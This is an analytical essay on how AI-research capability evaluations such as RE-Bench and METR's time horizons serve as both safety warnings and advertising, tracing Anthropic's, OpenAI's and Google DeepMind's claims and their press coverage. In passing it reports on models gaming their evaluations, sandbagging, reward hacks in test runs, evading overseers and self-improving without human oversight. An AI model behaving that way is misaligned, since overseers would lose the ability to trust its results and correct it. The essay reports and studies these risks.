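# Dangerous Capability Results as Advertising for Automated AI Research

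## What tests of AI research ability measure, and why one score can warn and sell

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computers or taking over the research that improves AI. In November 2025 the San Francisco start-up Intology launched Locus, its research software, presenting it as the first AI system to beat human experts at AI research (Intology, 2025). Its main evidence was a score on one such evaluation, RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that the non-profit evaluator METR built to track the last of these dangers.

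The test could serve both purposes because the ability that worries safety researchers is one that companies very much want to have.

### Why AI research counts as a dangerous capability

AI developers make progress by combining computing power, data and the work of skilled people. METR worries mainly about AI taking over the people's work, as its researcher David Rein explained in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. If AI systems could do most of what human researchers now do, the pace of improvement might rise very fast, since each better system would also be a better researcher. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn, with little human work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which many years of progress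 at the current rate happen in months.

Rein gave two reasons for alarm. The first was that one organisation could pull so far ahead that it gains a dangerous share of power. The second was that the arguments for thinking a model safe could stop holding without anyone noticing, because a new model might understand its tests well enough to game them, or reason in ways its overseers cannot detect, while the company is rushing to make progress. He did not treat the acceleration as certain. Computing power and data may limit progress however many artificial researchers a company can run, and nobody knows by how much. But a company that waits to see may find out too late, which is a fair argument for testing early.

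Developers have written the worry into their safety policies as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The company must then tighten its security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a research agent of superhuman ability. The other would be making a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

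The speed criterion is loose. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that a fivefold acceleration lasting several months would allow about three years' worth of progress before the threshold is reached. It also objects that OpenAI never defined a "generational" improvement and certifies the result itself. According to the post, Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling. OpenAI has since begun rewriting its rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Thresholds do have consequences, at least in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, a designation that brought stronger safeguards for release.

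AI research differs from the other dangers on such lists because the dangerous capability is also one that companies want to build and sell. Every company has customers, starting with its own engineers, for a model that makes training code run faster, but none has customers for a model that walks a novice through making a pathogen. OpenAI's framework says that self-improvement could bring helpful capabilities sooner and also create new problems for human control. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, puts "building an automated AI researcher" under the first of the company's three main goals. For a company with that goal, a rising score on a danger test is also evidence of progress.

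### Running the test, and what moves the score

In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR co-founder Beth Barnes said that evaluators start with a story of how something very bad could happen, work out what the AI would have to do in that story, and turn those activities into tasks they can code, run and repeat. Each step makes the test less realistic. The most realistic test might be a project that takes several weeks and uses thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing, so evaluators mostly use shorter, cheaper substitutes, and more of them to average out luck.

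RE-Bench is a set of such stand-ins. METR rates each of its seven tasks at eight hours of expert work (Intology put it at several days in its announcement). In one task, Rein explained, the contestant has to repair a neural network whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it, have been scrambled in an unknown way. The contestant does this by analysing data and training the network further. The task requires some feel for how such networks behave, and a program can score the result.

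A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, passes back the results and repeats the cycle, and the model and scaffold together are called an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff try a new model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with ability. They then run the model on a separate, larger test set, so that their adjustments cannot be tailored to its answers. This effort to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, software and computing, is called elicitation. Some scaffolds have the model propose several actions, review them and take the best one, which gets a better attempt from the same model but uses more computing.

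Weak elicitation and faulty tasks both lower scores, so a zero can result from the set-up. Barnes recalled a research engineer from Anthropic who scored zero on one of METR's tests after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed. She also warned that some tasks work on a researcher's laptop but are impossible in a data centre, because an outside service flags the agent as a bot.

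The time budget matters just as much. The standard example is the first comparison of humans and agents on RE-Bench, which METR ran in 2024 with models that are now long out of date. As The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* summarised the results, the human experts got little done in the first two hours but then kept improving, while the agents made progress almost at once and later tended to get stuck in loops. A short time limit would therefore have favoured the agents and a long one the experts, so a claim that agents are "better than human experts" is meaningless without a time limit.

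Today's models do not get stuck so easily, and some evaluators have moved from comparing AI with people to measuring uplift. Uplift is how much more people get done, or how much faster they work, with an AI system than without it, or with a newer system than with an older one. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active human time to speed up a script that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and a different time limit could have given a different ratio.

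Tests also limit how much computing an agent can use, usually in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In 2025 METR allowed its agents around 8 million tokens per attempt, which Rein estimated was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person to do one of the longer tasks. For one of those tasks, giving an agent "the same resources as humans" could mean one attempt if time is equal, or ten or more if money is equal.

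How an evaluator counts those attempts can change the score substantially. METR runs each task six times independently and works from the success rate. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be 50%. If a task counted as solved when any of the six runs solved it, the same runs would give a score of about 66%. Keeping the best of several attempts also raises the score on tasks with a sliding scale, such as those in RE-Bench.

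METR then uses software and human reviewers to search the runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task, and re-scores those runs. A company that skips this check will tend to report a higher score.

An AI agent's result also depends on which people it is compared with and how long they worked. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) converted RE-Bench's continuous scores into passes and failures, using the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours as the pass mark. An agent that passes has matched a typical expert after one working day on an unfamiliar problem, not the best expert or what the same expert would reach in a week. Familiarity makes a large difference. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff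 who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite and changed the software that runs it. The estimates for the 14 models it re-tested shifted, though generally within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026).

### The time horizon

RE-Bench tasks are all the same length, so they cannot place a weak model and a strong one on a common scale. For that METR uses the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues computed it from 170 tasks, RE-Bench among them, that take people anything from a second to 30 hours. For each task they took the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, and for a minority of tasks they relied on estimates. Then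 they fitted a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The S-shaped logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the input to σ is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

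The 50% success threshold is a convention, and changing it greatly changes the reported horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. If a model has a two-hour horizon at 50% and the factor is five, it succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks. From the same runs, a company could truthfully say that its model handles 24-minute tasks dependably, that it has a two-hour horizon, or that it has completed ten-hour tasks, and it would probably choose the last for a press release.

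People also misread the term "time horizon". It measures how hard a task is by how long the task takes a person, not how long an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. Intology's announcement instead used "time horizons" to mean how long its experiments ran. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's view that readers often misinterpreted METR's original chart because its measures are complex.

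The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in early 2025. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) estimates that the error bars span about a factor of two in each direction. Equal steps on the scale are also not equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the tenfold climb from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

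### Why evaluators choose generous settings

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities lean towards high scores on purpose. A false alarm wastes some of a company's money and time on unnecessary safeguards, but a missed ability may lead the company to run or sell a system without the safeguards it needs. Most people in the field think a miss is much worse, so evaluators give the model good tools, a large budget and several tries. The score they get is an upper-bound result, meant to show the most a system could do rather than what it usually does.

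If a model fails such a test despite every advantage, that is real reassurance, but a pass shows much less because the advantages may have contributed to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some evaluations can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. The company has also treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule this out. This caution is sensible, but it also allows a developer to announce that its model may have reached a dangerous level of ability when the tests have only failed to show the opposite. Advertisers focus on the pass, although it is the weaker evidence, because it is the result worth announcing.

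A result presented as an upper bound can still understate what a model can do. OpenAI's document treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in use, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. Barnes acknowledged in 2024 that METR had no good evidence of upper bounds and could not rule out that some untried trick would make a model far more capable. She had found it mildly reassuring, though, that outside users surpassed METR's pre-release GPT-4 results in fewer ways than METR had expected. Models might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and OpenAI's 2025 policy asks for a conservative allowance where elicitation cannot overcome it.

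The same score can therefore overstate how well a system does everyday work and understate what it could do in the worst case. A safety team can accept this because it mostly cares about the worst case. But a buyer needs to know how the system handles routine work on the first try with untidy code, and tests with generous conditions aren't designed to measure that.

### Who reads the number

If a model reaches the human pass mark on RE-Bench, the developer's safety staff will ask whether a threshold is near and whether the safeguards are ready. Regulators will want to know whether the company measured what it promised to measure and acted on the result. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Policymakers less involved in the details see these results in summaries. *The METR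 Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, notes that METR's time-horizon chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

A customer sees the score as a day of expert labour at a fraction of the price. Investors care less about the current score than about how fast scores are rising, because a company's value depends on what its later models will do. A chart of scores that double every few months makes a persuasive case for that value. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting the chart endlessly, often with the message that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. Coast FM's February 2026 news story *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that the chart provokes "excitement and unease".

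Rival developers, the hardest audience to observe, can learn that something is possible, and sometimes how. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, but kept the right to redact. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Companies have many reasons to keep secrets, and this explanation flatters Anthropic. Taken at face value, however, it suggests that Anthropic thought the working details would be valuable to competitors and the main conclusions fairly harmless. If so, the harm from publishing depends heavily on how much a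 publication contains.

### What counts as advertising

Advertising, in this dispute, is better defined as any public use of a test result that makes an AI system, its maker or the technology as a whole look more valuable to people who might buy it, fund it, work on it or compete with it, whether or not anybody intended that effect. A definition that required intent would include Intology, which meant to promote its product, but would presumably exclude METR's chart, since METR's stated purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Yet the chart is the more important case, because it may have done more for the industry's reputation than any start-up's announcement.

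The definition is so broad that almost any high score counts as advertising once people start sharing it. Calling a result advertising is therefore not an accusation, and it leaves three separate questions open: whether the claim is true, whether anyone uses it to promote something, and whether that use changes what anyone does.

Checking whether a claim is true means examining the conditions behind the score and preferably running the test again. A claim that is stronger than its evidence is an overclaim, even if the score is genuine. For example, the same runs could be reported as "matched the average expert on seven eight-hour tasks" or as "outperforms human experts at AI research". It is easier to establish that a result was used for promotion, because anyone can read the launch posts, share prospectuses and speeches.

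Whether a result changed what people did is much harder to establish. An investor may have seen the chart before investing, or a laboratory may have hired more people after a rival's good result, but to show that the result made a difference, one would have to know what they would have done without it. Most of them had also used the products, talked to the engineers and read the news. A claim's accuracy and how long it circulates are also poor measures of its effect, since a true claim can circulate for years among people who had already made up their minds, and an overclaim may raise money even if it is discredited within a week.

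## Company documents: how AI developers present their own research automation

AI developers hold most of the evidence about how far AI has taken over their own research, because only they can count the code, question the staff and time the experiments. They write about it in blog posts for the general public, risk reports mainly for regulators and safety researchers, and prospectuses for people deciding whether to buy shares. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published all three within five months, so readers can compare what the company told each audience about the same work.

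### "When AI builds itself"

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share offering. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark for its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They argued that Claude already did most of the company's coding, was good at running experiments specified by people, and was getting better at choosing what to try next. They wrote that if this continued, recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They added that it had not happened yet and was not inevitable, and they wanted developers to have a way to pause together.

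Anthropic's most prominent figure is that its engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to. The introduction compares current output with 2021–2025, while the body compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Both comparisons cannot be exactly right, because Anthropic reports that output per engineer was flat until 2024 and climbed during 2025, so an average that includes 2025 is a higher baseline. More importantly, Anthropic says in the body that lines of code measure quantity and not quality, and that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", but the introduction omits this warning.

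A simple calculation suggests the overstatement could be large. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on work that all useful code requires, such as deciding what to build and checking the results. If writing code took no time, they could spend at most twice as much time on the other work, so their useful output could at most double. A commenter made this point in the discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa of what the eightfold figure implied for researchers' productivity. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion. For useful output to rise eightfold this way, coding would have to have filled seven-eighths of the working week, which seems unlikely. Claude may also be speeding up the rest of the work, but much of the new code is probably less useful per line than the old. Anthropic mentions exploratory tools and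 long-postponed clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done.

Anthropic also gives two figures for the share of its code that Claude writes. By the company's measurement, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but according to a footnote, that figure includes scripts and experimental code. In this case, the company used the more conservative figure in its main text.

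Anthropic based its productivity estimate on a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams. It asked how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. Respondents had to compare their current work with working without AI, which many of them had stopped doing long before. Anthropic expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower" and, in a footnote, cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate such gains.

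Anthropic had recent reason for caution, because METR (2026) had concluded in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that an earlier staff survey in that report provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The last objection also applies to the March poll. A December study by Anthropic (2025) combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 long interviews and data on how staff used Claude, which at least gives some way to check self-reports.

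The largest multiple in the document comes from a test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Favaro and Clark concluded that in this part of research Claude had gone "from super helpful to superhuman in under a year".

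Anthropic withdraws much of this in a footnote. It writes that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, that the result should not be read as a speed-up of real training, and that the absolute multiple "is not the figure to anchor on". The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is weaker than "superhuman" suggests, since Anthropic gives no figure for what a person would reach in a week.

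Another experiment did give people about a week. The problem, from AI safety, was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of a performance gap that the contestant closes:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 an hour. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many working hours. The low price may be all that attracts a research manager, but the comparison of skill was uneven. Two big caveats, both stated by Anthropic, are that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models and that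 humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Agents that can try many variations are well suited to a problem that already has a reliable score, but finding such problems is a large part of research.

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement, where it thinks people still do better. It picked 129 moments in real working sessions from early 2026 at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

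Since every human choice in the set had room for improvement, a model could do well by suggesting almost any sensible alternative. Anthropic acknowledged that this wasn't a like-for-like comparison and offered the figures as a way to track models over time. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Pooling the two sets would give Mythos Preview a win rate of about 42%. Neither set was a random sample, so the pooled figure isn't a meaningful estimate, but it shows how much the headline number depends on which cases were selected. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, although a Claude model was still the judge.

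Nearly all of these objections come from Anthropic's own text, and most advertisers would disclose less, but Anthropic places them poorly. The eightfold claim is in the introduction and its correction is much further down, while the warnings about the 52-fold speed-up and the 20% result are in footnotes.

### Which caveats reached the press

The next day, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code and that engineers shipped roughly eight times as much code as before 2025. She gave a clearer baseline than Anthropic's introduction, but left out the staff poll, the experiments and the warning that the eightfold figure overstates the gain. The Decoder, a news site about AI, put the looser 90% estimate in its headline. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its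 own code* covered the experiments, but reported that Claude had "matched" the human's judgement, whereas Anthropic had written that Claude beat the human's choice.

| Anthropic's figure | Anthropic's caveat | In the press |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much merged code per engineer | Almost certainly overstates the productivity gain | Nolan gives the figure without the caveat |
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code | The 90% estimate includes scripts and experimental code | Nolan uses 80%; The Decoder has "over 90%" in its headline |
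| Staff estimate 4 times the output | True gain probably somewhat lower | Nolan omits figure and caveat |
| 52-fold speed-up of training code | Not a real-world training speed-up | Nolan omits figure and caveat |
| Model's next step beats the human's in 64% of 129 cases | Anthropic chose cases where the human had gone astray | The Next Web calls them "difficult junctures" |

News stories are more likely to repeat a number from the introduction than its qualification. A few articles are a small sample, and a short news story has to leave things out, but the pattern is predictable enough that a company with experienced press staff should expect it.

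Journalists did raise doubts, mostly about Anthropic's motives for publishing. Nolan reported that some observers saw the timing as a way to stir up hype before the share sale. Scientific American made the same connection and quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had written that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Fortune's coverage gave no indication that Anthropic itself doubted its most striking number.

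The timing is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks. A month before the post, Clark had put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and the Anthropic Institute had already announced research on the subject. The funding round that valued the company at $965 billion also came before the post. This history makes it unlikely that the company took up the theme in the week of the filing, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because Anthropic was presumably preparing its share sale throughout this period.

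### Smaller numbers in the risk report

In August 2026, ten weeks after the post, Anthropic gave a much lower figure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in its new risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

This does not contradict the eightfold figure, because the overall pace of research differs from code per engineer. *When AI builds itself* explains the connection with Amdahl's law from computing, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic had already found that human review of code was becoming a bottleneck. Still, the June post alone would have given readers the impression of a much faster company than the August report alone.

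A high number in the risk report would also have been awkward, because Anthropic's safety threshold for accelerated research is reportedly a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public report with METR's account of the private version. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

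"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of Anthropic's estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold. Anthropic stressed a large number when telling the public how fast things were moving, and a small one when a large one would have brought obligations, which suggests that it does not simply publish the largest number available.

### The 26% estimate

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The stated aim was to let the public, outside experts and governments see what was happening inside the laboratories. The paper's most quoted result was that Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

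According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic began by extracting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July. The company grouped them under 542 headings, 378 at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it needs no human help. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the measured work reached AL5, and over 90% involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

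The 26% is therefore an estimate by Anthropic's product of its own importance. That doesn't make it wrong, and reading 15,000 tasks by hand would have been slow, but people outside the company cannot easily check the grades. The steep rise from February may overstate the improvement, because a measure that counts the work above a fixed line can jump when a new model slightly improves many tasks that sit just below it. The figure also does not measure speed, since a task that Claude leads may still wait days for a training run.

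Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) sensibly kept "leads" in quotation marks in its first sentence. Anthropic also published figures on oversight. According to IT之家, a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look, and people review about 50 of them. An advertiser would not obviously want to publish that number, so its inclusion gives some support to Anthropic's claim that it published the measurements to inform people.

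METR provided outside confirmation in November, when it published an assessment based on internal evidence that Anthropic had shared with it and then largely redacted. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

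News coverage gave METR's caveats little prominence, much as it had with Anthropic's. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The opening did not mention that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure and perhaps fastest.

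### The prospectus: growth story and risk factor

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. The amendment describes research automation both as a danger and as the way the company expects to grow.

The code figures rose again in the amended filing. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, and that average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, compared with eight times in June. The two documents may count slightly different things, but if they are comparable, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter.

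The 45-fold increase in code volume overstates how much more productive the engineers became. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR estimated that the pace of model improvement had increased by a factor of about two. Thef​igures get smaller as they come closer to measuring how quickly the company can produce a better model, which is what matters for both safety and profit. Code volume is the easiest of the three to measure and gives the most impressive number.

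Anthropic also told investors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (translated from Europa Press's Spanish). The company said this was based on internal estimates and on expectations about future models, not current ones. The disclosure is a warning that progress could become too fast for the company to measure and control. To an investor, it is also a forecast that the company's research is about to speed up sharply, and it would be hard to give the warning without implying the forecast.

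Other passages are plainer warnings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer does not intend) could undermine that research or introduce flaws into future models. It also wrote that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

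The growth story is clearer in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he interprets as recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it would lose to its rivals without it. This is his interpretation of a long document, but it fits what the company had been writing since June.

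Under American law, investors can sue over misleading statements or omissions in a prospectus, so a company's lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. A risk factor about human extinction may be sincere, but it also gives the company legal protection. The code figures are probably accurate as counts, because the company could be sued over misleading figures too.

The prospectus also offers a partial test of whether frightening claims are meant to attract money. If they are, they should be most vivid in the document Anthropic wrote for investors. Nolan thought they were, calling its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's statements on risk for years, disagreed. He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment as a mostly ordinary problem and tried to sound like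 a normal business. Both can be right, since Nolan compared the prospectus with those of other companies and Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is more relevant to this test, and it counts against the idea that Anthropic thinks warnings of catastrophe attract investors. The prospectus did still feature fast automation prominently.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

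In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He admitted that OpenAI might completely fail, but argued that the public had an interest in knowing the goal. Altman made the announcement the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money from investors, so its timing deserves the same suspicion as Anthropic's.

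Neither job title came with a test that an outsider could apply. A system that debugs training runs for human researchers would count as a research intern by some definitions but not others. In September 2026, the month of the first target, OpenAI still listed the automated researcher first among its goals, but that doesn't show whether it had met the intern target.

OpenAI's 2026 target, an automated research intern, would fall well short of the mid-career engineer in its "High" threshold, so the company could meet it without triggering the safeguards. The 2028 target, a true automated researcher, is harder to reconcile with the company's safety policy because it would come close to the "Critical" threshold, which the policy treats as a reason to stop.

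Launch posts and system cards can differ in the same way. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it described the model as its first to have been instrumental in its own creation. Its engineers had used early versions to debug the training run, manage deployment and diagnose test results. In the system card for the same model, OpenAI concluded that it did not reach the High threshold for self-improvement. Both claims can be true, because helping with debugging is far short of replacing an engineer. But customers who read the launch post got a stronger impression of the model's role in building itself than safety researchers who read the system card.

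Google DeepMind's claims have been more modest. In May 2025 it presented AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Google's Gemini models to propose and test algorithms. AlphaEvolve made an important computing routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training overall by 1%. Google published both figures, so readers can see how little a large improvement in one step may speed up the whole process. In February 2026 its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reported better results on RE-Bench than the previous model's, but still placed the model below the alert level for machine-learning research in Google's safety framework. Intology had used a good score on the same benchmark to announce a system that beat human experts, so developers can evidently present good RE-Bench results to suit very different purposes.

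### The charge of promotion by fear

Complaints that AI companies advertise by frightening people are older than the current models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Many researchers dismissed this as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later co-wrote *When AI builds itself*.

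When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in February 2019, it knew less about the model's risks than it did by November, and waiting nine months was a precaution with little downside. Critics cite GPT-2 as the original false alarm, and the model does look harmless now. The episode shows that a mistaken warning can still attract enormous attention, but it is poor evidence that the people who gave the warning did not believe it.

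In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product and turns the promised benefits into dangers. He was writing about academics and journalists, who in his view spread the industry's marketing while believing that they opposed it. The term fits Anthropic's warnings about itself less exactly, since the company has its own data and does not need to rely on anyone else's claims. It better describes coverage that cites the eightfold figure as a reason for alarm without mentioning the caveat.

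In April 2026 Altman accused Anthropic of marketing by fear over Mythos, a model the company had declined to release publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which had itself withheld GPT-2. Five months after his accusation, OpenAI announced that its own next model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture agenda" to slow its rivals, which the company denies. Assessing Altman's charge requires evidence about whether fear attracts customers and investors, while assessing Sacks's requires examining whether the rules Anthropic supports would burden its competitors.

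One reply is that companies owe the public this information. If AI is speeding up AI development, governments and citizens have a strong interest in finding out before the effects reach them, and only the companies can tell them. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar argument in a December 2025 post, which described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. This is a good reason to publish, but a much weaker reason to open with lines of code when the same company could have given its estimate of the overall acceleration, as it did in August.

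Defenders also point out that withholding a model costs revenue. A company interested only in sales would not usually do that, so Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is better evidence of sincerity than any essay. The cost is hard to estimate, though, because Anthropic could still use the model for its own research, and the publicity may have helped to sell its other models. The company has also not made every sacrifice that its warnings might seem to require. In February 2026 it dropped its central promise never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate, as Nolan recounted in June. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". That argument is reasonable, but it means that the company has given up less because of its warnings than it might have.

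The most convincing reply to the suspicion of marketing is that a claim can be both useful to the company and true. Anthropic profits if investors believe that AI is accelerating its research, but METR, which was not selling shares, concluded from the internal evidence that it probably was. The suspicion still helps in deciding how much to discount claims that only the company can check. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Anthropic's research has accelerated substantially, to treat "about twice as fast" as a rough estimate, and to give very little weight to the figure of 45.

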